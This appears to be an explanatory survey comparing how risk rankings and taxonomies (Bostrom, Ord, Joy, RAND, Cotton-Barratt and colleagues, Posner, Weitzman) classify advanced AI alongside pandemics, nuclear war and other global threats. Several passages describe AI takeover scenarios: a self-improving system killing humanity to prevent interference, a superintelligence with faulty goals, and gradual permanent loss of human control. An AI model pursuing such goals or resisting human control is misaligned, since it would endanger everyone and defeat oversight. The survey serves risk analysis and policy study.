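# How Rankings of Long-Run Global Threats Classify Advanced AI

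## What it means to rank technologies as threats to humanity

Since about 2000, philosophers, economists, forecasters, business groups and governments have drawn up lists of the events that could do humanity the most harm over the coming decades or centuries. Most of these lists include nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and asteroid impacts. There is less agreement about advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. Some authors put it at the top and others barely mention it.

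Two books sit at opposite ends of the range of views on AI. The economists Wagner and Weitzman (2015), in *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, an extract from their book *Climate Shock*, treated the chance of a robot takeover as "so small as to be ignorable". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, ranked AI first, with a one in ten chance of ruining humanity's prospects within a century. They disagree about the odds, and would still disagree if they shared the same definitions. But they also differ over what counts as a catastrophe and how far ahead to look, and those choices affect the ranking of every other threat too.

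### Definitions, horizons and multipliers

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress ordered a government assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks and defined both terms. Under the definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

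The first definition is broad. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the study that the research organisation RAND carried out under the Act, sets beside it a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, taken from a paper submitted to the United Nations. The influenza of 1918–1920 meets that threshold, and cancer nominally meets it every year. In *Global Existential Risks*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke quotes a much higher threshold from the same assessment's discussion of climate and health, the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people. Covid-19, whose death toll Ord puts above 25 million in *The Precipice Revisited*, meets the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. The World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, has a much lower threshold than either. *The Era of Global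 Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Forum's definition of a global risk requires only significant harm to "several countries or industries".

The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than most research does. Willis and colleagues trace the wider meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which included outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. A world dictatorship that never ended would count, even if nobody died. The difference matters for AI because some of the outcomes people fear would leave humans alive but no longer in charge. Beard and colleagues describe the wider meaning as the usual one, though they suggest giving extinction a separate name.

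Nuclear war shows how much a threat's rank can depend on which of the two concepts a ranking uses. Willis and colleagues write of hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones, which puts it near the top of any list of global catastrophes. Ord rated it much lower as an existential risk, partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

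A ranking also depends on its horizon, the period it covers. Willis and colleagues use a probability of about 1 in 15,000 per year for a volcanic supereruption, which comes to about 1 in 7,500 over two years and 1 in 150 over a century. Unlike that yearly chance, the risk from a new technology changes over time. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2060 could rank it last over two years, because it would not exist yet, and first over a century.

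Rankings use widely different time horizons. Congress asked for estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over ten, according to the U.S. Code. Ord's estimates cover a century. The choice of horizon can change the ranking even within one survey. Beard and colleagues note that in the World Economic Forum's 2022 survey, societal and environmental worries led over the next five years, while environmental threats took all five top places over ten years.

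A risk multiplier makes other threats more likely or more severe, whether or not it is a threat by itself. Ord calls these multipliers "risk factors", and an interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books described them as things that would not end humanity but could leave it much more susceptible to threats that might. AI can be both a threat and a multiplier. A language model that helps a novice make a pathogen raises the risk of a pandemic, even if no AI system ever escapes human control.

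### The technologies that recur

Six technologies come up repeatedly in these rankings. Bostrom was already discussing three of them together in 2002: nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

- Nuclear weapons draw their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a large exchange would kill first by blast, fire and radiation, then perhaps by famine as soot dimmed the sun.
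- Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that someone has altered to spread more easily or kill more often, and they could get out through a laboratory accident or an attack.
- Molecular nanotechnology is a still hypothetical way of building objects molecule by molecule, and the best-known fear about it concerns tiny machines that copy themselves without limit.
- Particle accelerators smash particles together at very high energies, which led some people to ask whether a collision could create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might swallow the Earth.
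- Geoengineering means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, for example with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and a sudden halt to such a programme could bring very rapid warming.
- Advanced AI could do great harm through misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of goals that differ from those its makers or users intended, or through people who use it as a weapon or a means of control.

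### Listing, classing and ranking

Anyone who builds a framework has to decide whether to include AI, which class to put it in, and where to rank it. Readers easily confuse these three decisions.

The 2022 Act shows how loose the first decision can be. Its examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and dangers from "emerging technologies". It does not name AI. Willis and colleagues interpreted "emerging technologies" to include AI and moved synthetic biology, the other obvious candidate, into their chapter on pandemics.

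Lists also change between editions. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, from the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, had separate entries for pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions and AI. The 2026 edition still has an entry for AI but not for the other two. Pandemics were still dangerous in 2026, so a threat's absence from a list is weak evidence that the threat has diminished.

The 2026 edition also illustrates the second decision. Its AI entry is titled "AI in military decision-making", which classes AI among the things that make war more dangerous. It would be a misreading to count the entry as evidence that the ranking includes the danger of a misaligned system taking control by itself.

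How hazards are classified can settle much of a ranking before anyone estimates a probability. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argued that sorting hazards into categories requires value choices that have important consequences for the resulting order. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus. If an analyst files the deaths under pandemics, pandemics look worse and only the stranger scenarios remain under AI. Filing them under AI makes AI look worse instead. If the analyst files them under both, adding the two categories together counts the same deaths twice.

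Some authors stop before the third decision. Willis and colleagues compared their six threats by how far the consequences would reach and how good the evidence was, but did not produce a single ranking.

### The criteria

Those who do rank draw on some mixture of seven criteria: probability, severity, reversibility, speed, quality of evidence, scope for prevention, and neglect.

Insurers multiply the chance of an event by the size of the loss. Davies (2024), in *Apocalypse Next*, a book on the economics of global catastrophes, starts from that product but breaks severity into extent, scale and duration. Extent is the area and number of people affected, which can include people not yet born. Scale runs from inconvenience to the loss of everything a person values. Duration is how long the damage lasts. Davies also separates loss from ruin, and the insurer's method works less well for ruin.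 A firm can absorb a small expected loss every year for decades, but if a loss bankrupts it, there are no later years over which to average that loss.

The duration of damage is related to its reversibility, but the two are worth distinguishing. *Prometheus unbound*, a report by Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn on how to evaluate risks, lists persistency (how long the damage lasts) separately from irreversibility (whether anyone can restore the earlier state). The loss of a forest is reversible because people can replant it, even though the damage may last a century, while the extinction of a species is irreversible.

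Klinke and Renn's list also includes delay, the time between the first event and its effects. Either a short or a long delay can make a threat worse, because a sudden disaster leaves no time to respond and a slow one may never prompt a response. Definitions with a death threshold tend to favour sudden disasters, and Willis and colleagues objected to the 10-million threshold partly for that reason. In their view, the steady integration of AI into critical infrastructure could lead to collapse through harms that build up slowly, with no single event to count.

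The case for ranking AI as a threat looks weakest on quality of evidence. Geologists have a record of past eruptions and impacts, and physicists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. It is unclear how a ranking should treat this lack of evidence. Some authors rank a threat lower because nobody can demonstrate it, while others rank it higher because a wide range of possible outcomes leaves room for very bad ones.

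Climate change is a real case of the second line of reasoning in reverse. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. For about forty years scientists put its likely range at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with roughly a one in six chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change then narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Ord concluded that the existential risk was lower than he had thought, because much of it had come from the chance of very high values. The threat moved down because scientists had learned more about how the planet responds to carbon dioxide, even though the response itself had not changed.

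The two remaining criteria concern the value of acting. One is scope for prevention, which can reverse a ranking based on probability. By Willis and colleagues' figures, a supereruption is several hundred times more likely in any century than the impact of a three-kilometre asteroid. But engineers have experimental ways to deflect an asteroid, while Willis and colleagues knew of no credible way to prevent an eruption. Someone with money to spend on prevention might therefore sensibly start with asteroids.

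Neglectedness measures how little others are already doing about a threat. *A critique of The Precipice* explains that people who try to direct charitable money to where it does the most good commonly judge problems by a combination of importance, tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness. The first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth million, so a threat can rank higher on this criterion without becoming more dangerous. Ord gives the example of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. When it left the field, nuclear war became more neglected, although the warheads themselves had not changed. Wagner and Weitzman put climate change first partly because of a similar consideration, the gap between current and necessary effort.

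### A worked example

Three hypothetical threats show how differently the criteria can rank the same dangers. Over some fixed period, threat A has a 20% chance of killing 1% of the world's people, B has a 1% chance of killing half of them, and C has a 0.4% chance of killing everyone. Expected deaths are the chance multiplied by the share killed and by a world population of 8 billion. A given sum of money would halve the chance of A but cut the chance of B or C by only a tenth.

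| Threat | Chance | Share killed | Expected deaths | Expected deaths averted by the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 16 million | 8 million |
| B | 1% | 50% | 40 million | 4 million |
| C | 0.4% | 100% | 32 million | 3.2 million |

A ranks first by probability and B by expected deaths. C ranks first if future generations count, even with little weight. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have lived later. C has a 0.4% chance of causing extinction, so its expected loss passes B's 40 million once those later lives number more than 2 billion, which brings the total above 10 billion.

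That result assumes that the half of humanity that survives B rebuilds completely. If the future at stake is very large, the present deaths hardly affect the comparison, which then depends on the chance that the survivors never recover. If that chance exceeds 40%, B again ranks above C, since 40% of 1% is 0.4%. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still rank B and C in opposite orders, because one of them doubts that civilisation would recover.

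The money does the most good when spent on A, even though A has the smallest expected toll of the three. There it averts 8 million expected deaths, twice as many as it would if spent on B. Counting future lives can change this ranking too, but it takes more of them than it does to change the ranking by expected toll. Spending on C becomes the better choice only if extinction would prevent more than 12 billion future lives, roughly the number of births in ninety years at the present rate.

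## Classifications by cause, scale and mechanism

Between 2000 and 2020, several authors proposed ways to classify threats. They classified AI quite differently, mostly because they used different criteria, from how a technology spreads to the motives of people who might misuse it.

### Technologies that copy themselves

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, put genetics, nanotechnology and robotics into one class for two reasons. First, engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots could all copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Second, they would require little beyond knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large operations. Joy expected the new technologies to put comparable destruction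 within reach of individuals and small groups.

AI comes into this class through robotics. Joy expected advances in molecular electronics to make computers about a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for an intelligent robot. He thought it would then be only a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the likely result to the arrival of North American mammals in South America, where they eliminated almost all the marsupials. In Moravec's scenario, robot industries bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans cannot afford to live.

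Joy's two criteria describe an engineered virus very well but AI less well. He treated copying inside computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network, and worried instead about copies that act in the physical world. That distinction is hard to maintain once software runs hospitals and power stations. The "knowledge alone" criterion also fits poorly, because developers need enormous data centres to build leading AI systems, although someone who steals or downloads a finished system needs much less. Self-replication is also absent from one of the scenarios that troubled Joy most, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to machines that they become too dependent on them to switch them off.

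In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that self-replication was a serious problem but objected to the "tunnel vision" of most technological prophecy. They argued that people who look only at the technology overestimate the threats and underestimate the solutions. This is a fair criticism of Joy's grouping, which does not account for inspections, vaccines or laws.

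### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks by how things would turn out, so that one technology could appear in several classes. There were four:

- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a far more capable successor to present humanity.
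- A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

He then ranked the bangs, roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. **Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology.** Self-copying machines the size of bacteria could eat or poison the biosphere. Bostrom thought them easier to build than any defence against them, and hard to regulate because they need no rare isotopes or large factories.
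2. **Nuclear war.** He doubted that an all-out war would certainly kill everyone. But nobody knew its climatic effects well, and future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did.
3. **The shutdown of a simulation.** If advanced civilisations run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors, people alive now may be living in one, and whoever runs it could end it.
4. **Badly programmed superintelligence.** The makers of an AI far beyond human ability might give it the wrong goal by mistake. Told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a giant calculator and kill the person who asked.
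5. **A genetically engineered pathogen.** A "doomsday virus" would combine a long latency with high mortality. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature.
6. **Accidental misuse of nanotechnology.** Careful engineers could avoid this "gray goo" scenario, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.
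7. **Something unforeseen.**
8. **Physics disasters.** Current theory seems to rule them out, and cosmic rays already collide at higher energies than accelerators reach, but physicists keep discovering strange phenomena.
9. **Naturally occurring disease.** Travel, the food trade and city life help a new disease to spread.
10. **An asteroid or comet.** A body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and with enough warning people could probably divert it.
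11. **Runaway global warming.** Bostrom hoped that technology would counteract it before it became truly dangerous.

Bostrom offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. It covers only extinction, so he left out supervolcanoes, which he considered too unlikely to kill all humans.

AI's fourth place applies only to bangs. A superintelligence with faulty goals also appears among the shrieks, where it takes over and imposes those goals on the future. Another of Bostrom's shrieks is a repressive world government, which a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence. The most serious whimper also involves AI. Machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly and modify themselves, so in open competition the most productive might crowd out everyone who spends resources on play or anything else without an economic return. Bostrom considered crunches much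 less likely than bangs and gave the shrieks "substantial probability", but he never combined the four lists into one ranking. AI's total could therefore exceed that of nanotechnology, which ranked first among bangs because of a scenario that now seems less plausible.

Bostrom argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable despite its dangers, because it could advise on policy and shorten the gap between nanotechnological weapons and defences against them. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Superintelligence's place as the fourth entry on his list was therefore not a recommendation to delay it.

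*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the whole typology for setting the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. Such a high bar lowers the rank of dangers that would kill very large numbers of people and then end, as it did for nuclear war in Ord's ranking.

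### Where the defences fail

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three components: the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads across the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit it. Unlike Joy's grouping, this classification accounts for the human efforts that stop most dangers from becoming catastrophes. In the paper's example, an asteroid hits because nobody has the technology to deflect it, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight undermines the food supply.

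Avin and colleagues sorted the critical systems into seven groups: physical systems, biogeochemical systems, cells, anatomy, whole organisms, ecosystems, and "sociotechnology" such as food and health systems. Harm can spread through global natural processes, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through biological, digital or cultural replicators. Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or the international order.

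The practical benefit comes from identifying components that several scenarios share. An asteroid impact, a supereruption and a nuclear war are unrelated causes, but each could block sunlight and starve people. Avin and colleagues concluded that ways of producing food without sunlight may therefore deserve more attention than any one of those threats would justify alone. They added that usefulness against several threats does not by itself make a policy a priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter.

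They placed eight scenarios, including a bioengineered pathogen and weaponised AI, on a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. They mentioned AI accidents in passing but did not place them on the grid. They also left out the third component, failures of prevention, because each failure splits a scenario into finer ones. For example, a pandemic that begins because governments underfund veterinary surveillance and one that begins with a laboratory leak are the same scenario on the grid but call for different policies.

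*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) covers only extinction risks and classifies them by the three defences a threat would have to break. Prevention stops the damage from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. Each risk gets one label for each defence.

- **Origin** concerns prevention. Natural risks need no human action. If a small number of people trigger the disaster, the risk is unseen when they do not know of the harm, an accident when they foresee but do not intend it, and malicious when they intend it. If very many people are involved, the matching labels are latent, commons and conflict.
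- **Scaling** concerns response. A large risk is global from the start. A leverage risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a handful of officers can launch a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does.
- **Endgame** concerns resilience. A disaster can kill everyone directly because it is everywhere (ubiquity), because people carry it with them (vector) or because someone hunts down the survivors (agency). It can also work indirectly, through damage to the environment (habitat) or the loss of some vital ability of society (capability).

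The classification gives different labels to two example nuclear wars. A false alarm that leads to a nuclear winter is an accident, leverage and habitat risk, while a conventional war that escalates until civilisation collapses permanently is a conflict, leverage and capability risk. The scheme classifies whole scenarios, from trigger to final outcome, and a technology can feature in any number of them.

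### Who could do it, and why they would

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, and that continued progress will therefore at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

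The danger depends on what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He distinguished four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type-1** arises when mass destruction becomes too easy, as it would have if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
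- **Type-2a** arises when a few powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them, as rival nuclear powers would if whoever struck first could expect to survive.
- **Type-2b** arises when a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Global warming would qualify if the climate were several times more sensitive than it is.
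- **Type-0** arises from a hidden risk in a technology that well-coordinated, well-meaning people would still choose to use, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

The remedy for Type-2a is strong global governance, while Type-1 needs policing so thorough that it amounts to constant surveillance. Changing people's motives would do little about Type-1. Bostrom thought that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to do so with a new weapon. If the answer could lie anywhere from one to a million, with every power of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing users covers only about 0.3 of the six powers of ten, or 5% of the range.

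### An engineered pathogen and advanced AI compared

Pathogens are easy to classify. Avin and colleagues described pandemics as attacks on the human body that spread by biological replication, with help from transport, air and water. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave a terrorist release of an engineered virus the labels "malicious", "cascading" and "vector". Bostrom imagined "moderately easy bio-doom", in which a semi-skilled team of five working for a year could kill billions with a single release, and classed it as Type-1.

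As their AI example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose a system that improves itself with unforeseen speed and kills humanity to stop people interfering with its objectives. They classified this scenario as "unseen", "leverage" and "agency", but allowed that it might be "cascading" instead. Bostrom named AI as a possible source of Type-2a vulnerability. He had in mind a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone less careful.

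The table adds further placements that follow from the authors' definitions.

| Basis of classification | Engineered pathogen | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The human body | Utilities, health and security systems; the human body if AI helps to design a pathogen |
| Spread | Biological replication, helped by travel | Digital networks and self-copying software; biological replication for an AI-designed pathogen |
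| Failure of prevention | Laboratory safety, or control over dangerous materials and knowledge | Developers' judgement, company incentives, regulation or agreements between states |
| Origin | Malicious; accident after a laboratory escape | Unseen, accident, malicious or commons |
| Scaling | Cascading | Leverage or cascading |
| Endgame | Vector | Agency, vector or capability |
| Vulnerability | Type-1; Type-2a for a state's weapon | Type-2a, Type-1, Type-2b or Type-0 |

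How an AI disaster is classified by origin depends partly on what people know. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called their example an unseen risk because no known algorithm behaved that way. Under their definitions, the same disaster with the same system would be an accident risk if developers had understood a warning about this behavior and gone ahead anyway. A disaster is malicious in origin if terrorists use AI to cause the harm, and it is a commons risk if whole economies come to depend on AI despite known dangers.

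A vulnerability's type can depend on what would have happened otherwise. In Bostrom's hypothetical version of the first nuclear test, careful calculations leave a 1% chance that the explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and the physicists go ahead for fear that Hitler will get the bomb first. Bostrom counted this as Type-2a because rivalry drove the decision. It would be Type-0 only if the physicists would have gone ahead without a rival. By this test, a company's release of a fatally flawed AI system is Type-2a if competition hurried the release and Type-0 if the company was simply mistaken, and even people inside the company might not know which.

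The two columns differ partly because they compare a pathogen, which is a particular kind of thing, with advanced AI, which is a whole technology. Biotechnology as a whole would also fall into many classes, and the single AI scenario that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified fits its classes as neatly as their pandemic does. But some of the difference would remain in a fairer comparison, because AI can cause harm through other threats on the list. Unlike a virus, an AI system, or someone using one, could attack a power grid, and could also help make the virus.

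### Gaps, double counting and missing probabilities

These schemes leave out some of the most discussed AI outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly exclude every existential risk other than extinction, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation counts deaths and lost output. Neither covers a world in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control of their future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include that outcome as one of three endpoints for classifying AI catastrophes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They note that it could happen gradually and amid material prosperity. Bostrom's 2002 scheme, however, can include it among the crunches or the shrieks.

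Sienicki and Sienicki also classify AI threats by how they start, distinguishing misalignment in an autonomous system, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. A catastrophe then has to pass through several stages, including spread, failed intervention and failed recovery. Each stage needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI system can misbehave is only a small part of an argument for extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes each risk along several dimensions and maps the causal pathways to harm, instead of assigning it to a single class. Both works treat AI as a family of threats, which fits the range of entries in the table better than treating it as one row in a list of technologies.

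Finer divisions do not remove the overlap with other threats. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies biological risk as misuse of AI, whereas the RAND assessment for Congress put synthetic biology under pandemics. This choice can change which threat ranks first. Suppose that AI-assisted pandemics have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, other pandemics 2%, and all other AI dangers 2.5%, and that these chances are small enough to add. Pandemics lead by 3% to 2.5% if the AI-assisted cases count as pandemics, but AI leads by 3.5% to 2% if they count as AI. Adding the higher figure for each threat gives 6.5% instead of the correct 5.5%, because it counts AI-assisted pandemics twice.

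A careful taxonomy can expose that mistake and point researchers to combinations nobody has studied. Avin and colleagues hoped theirs would do so, though they admitted that even a complete search of the grid would not rule out surprises. A taxonomy cannot supply the percentages, however. Bostrom used his own judgement to order the bangs after he had drawn up the classes. He gave one overall figure, a subjective chance of existential disaster of at least 25%, and did not divide it among the four classes.

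Cotton-Barratt and colleagues came closest to a bridge between classes and numbers. They wrote the probability that a risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. Halving any one of the three halves p, so a planner should look for the factor that is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, which leaves prevention and resilience as the places to spend money.

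The labels do give some guidance about the factors. An agency risk should have a high e, because a deliberate adversary can anticipate survivors' plans and respond to them, while a virus may never reach an isolated island. But the ranking also depends on c, and people who agree on every label can still disagree about c by a factor of fifty. Suppose, again hypothetically, that an engineered pathogen has c = 20%, g = 10% and e = 1%, which makes p = 0.02%, and that AI has g = 50% and e = 50%. If c for AI is 5%, then its p is 1.25%, about sixty times the pathogen's. If c for AI is 0.1%, its p is 0.025% and the two threats are nearly level.

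Severity is also hard to infer from a list of classes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives four examples of catastrophic AI risk (disrupted infrastructure, compromised energy systems, biological risks and military escalation) and says that each may have its own distribution of losses, with unknown averages, spread and extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cited other people's probability estimates, including those from a 2015 study of the Global Challenges Foundation's twelve risks, which ranged from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios.

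## How climate economists compared AI with other worst cases

Economists usually compare threats by how much people should be willing to pay to avoid them. Between 2004 and 2015, several economists and legal scholars, most of them concerned mainly with climate change, tried to do this for the worst outcomes imaginable. Most of their lists included some form of advanced AI, but none of these writers analysed it as closely as climate change.

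### Posner's four catastrophes

The American judge Richard Posner set out an early version of the approach in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Parson's long review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner divided catastrophes into four categories and examined one from each: asteroid impacts for natural disasters, strangelets for scientific accidents, global warming for the side effects of economic activity, and bioterrorism for deliberate attacks. He quickly dismissed most other candidates. He judged volcanoes and natural pandemics too small to count, and he thought self-replicating nano-machines and superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people would need decades of scientific advance before they became real threats. He described the machines in the film *The Matrix* in affectionate detail but made no calculation for AI.

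For the other four he used what he called inverse cost–benefit analysis. He divided the amount people already spend each year by the loss from a disaster, rather than multiplying the loss by its chance, as insurers do. The result is the yearly chance at which that spending would be about right. If the real chance is much higher, people should spend more.

In 2004 the world spent about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. Posner assumed that a two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. That spending made sense only if the yearly chance of such an impact was about 1 in 800 million, but the estimate was about 1 in 250,000.

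| Threat | Yearly chance implied by spending | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 100 million | Once every 50–100 million years |
| Two-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Strangelets | 1 in 600 million, if spending is $1 million | Upper bounds from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year |
| Abrupt climate change | 1 in 39,000, or 1 in 10,000 after Parson's corrections | 0.1% to several per cent this century |
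| Bioterrorism | 2 in a million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year (Parson's guess) |

Parson agreed that all four threats deserved more effort but thought Posner's method was poor. Posner compared the loss with total spending, but the right amount to spend depends on how much the next dollar would achieve. If nothing can reduce a threat, nothing should be spent on it, however likely it is. Posner's loss estimates were also inconsistent. For abrupt climate change he assumed a permanent 20% fall in output, which Parson thought barely qualified as a catastrophe.

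Posner's treatment of extinction was stranger. He put the cost of extinction by a ten-kilometre asteroid at $600 trillion, a fifth of his figure for the smaller asteroid, which would kill only a quarter of the population. He reached the $600 trillion by cutting the value of a life to $50,000, as he did for any risk below one in a million a year, and counting all 6 billion people twice to allow for future generations.

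Even with this low figure, Posner's method would have made superintelligent machines hard to ignore if he had thought them possible at the time. Suppose the world had been spending $1 million a year on the danger. That would have been enough only if the yearly chance of extinction was below about 1 in 600 million. Posner could leave AI out because he thought the chance was practically nil for several decades. This was a forecast about timing, which later events could test, not a finding that such machines would be safe.

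### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Posner had to guess at his probabilities. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman concluded that not knowing the probabilities of extreme outcomes is itself a reason to pay more to avoid them. He called this result the "dismal theorem". It depends on the probability distribution having a fat tail, which means that outcomes become unlikely only slowly as they get more extreme.

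1. **An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people.** Weitzman assumed that its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit.
2. **A familiar distribution causes no trouble.** Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and that economists know how wide the curve is. Its tails shrink so fast that the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite.
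3. **Nobody knows how wide the curve is.** Economists have to estimate its width from n observations and whatever they knew beforehand, which Weitzman represented by a number k. Their forecast is then an average over many possible bell curves, and the few very wide ones supply most of the extreme outcomes. The average has a fat tail, whose probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre. The power is n + k, so more knowledge means a thinner tail.
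4. **The losses outrun the probabilities.** As disasters get worse, their probability falls like a power while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The exponential always wins in the end, so the average is infinite for any finite number of observations.
5. **A floor makes the answer finite but arbitrary.** Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below a level D, which stands for death. He derived D from a number λ, modelled on the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. If η is 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

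Under the theorem, the average in step 4 grows without limit as λ increases, whatever n and k are. Studies suggest a λ of around 100 for an individual. For a catastrophe, λ has to represent something like the value of civilisation or of all life on Earth, which nobody knows how to measure. An economist can get a finite answer only by choosing a value for λ, and the answer may depend more on this choice than on anything scientists have observed.

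### What it is worth to remove a small chance

Weitzman illustrated the point with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With η at 2 and λ at 1,000, he found that people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it.

The calculation is short. Count death as zero, and let present consumption equal 1. The utility of consuming C is then 1 + λ − 1/C, which comes to λ at the present level. If people do nothing about a catastrophe with probability q, their expected utility is (1 − q)λ. If they give up a share w of their consumption to remove the danger, they get 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) for certain. The most they should pay is the share that makes the two equal:

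w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's example, qλ is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so w is 5/6, or 83%. If the chance is 0.01% instead, qλ is 0.1 and w is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Reducing the chance by a factor of fifty therefore reduces the payment only by a factor of about nine.

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

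These percentages are less drastic than they look. The estimate of 100 for λ compares the value of a life with a year's consumption, so they are most naturally read as the share of one year's consumption that people would give up, once, to remove the whole danger. Even so, two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% could reasonably want to spend very different amounts, one 1% and the other 50%, because the second values civilisation a hundred times as highly. The formula depends only on the product of q and λ, so a disagreement about values matters as much as an equally large disagreement about probability.

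### Prior knowledge and observations

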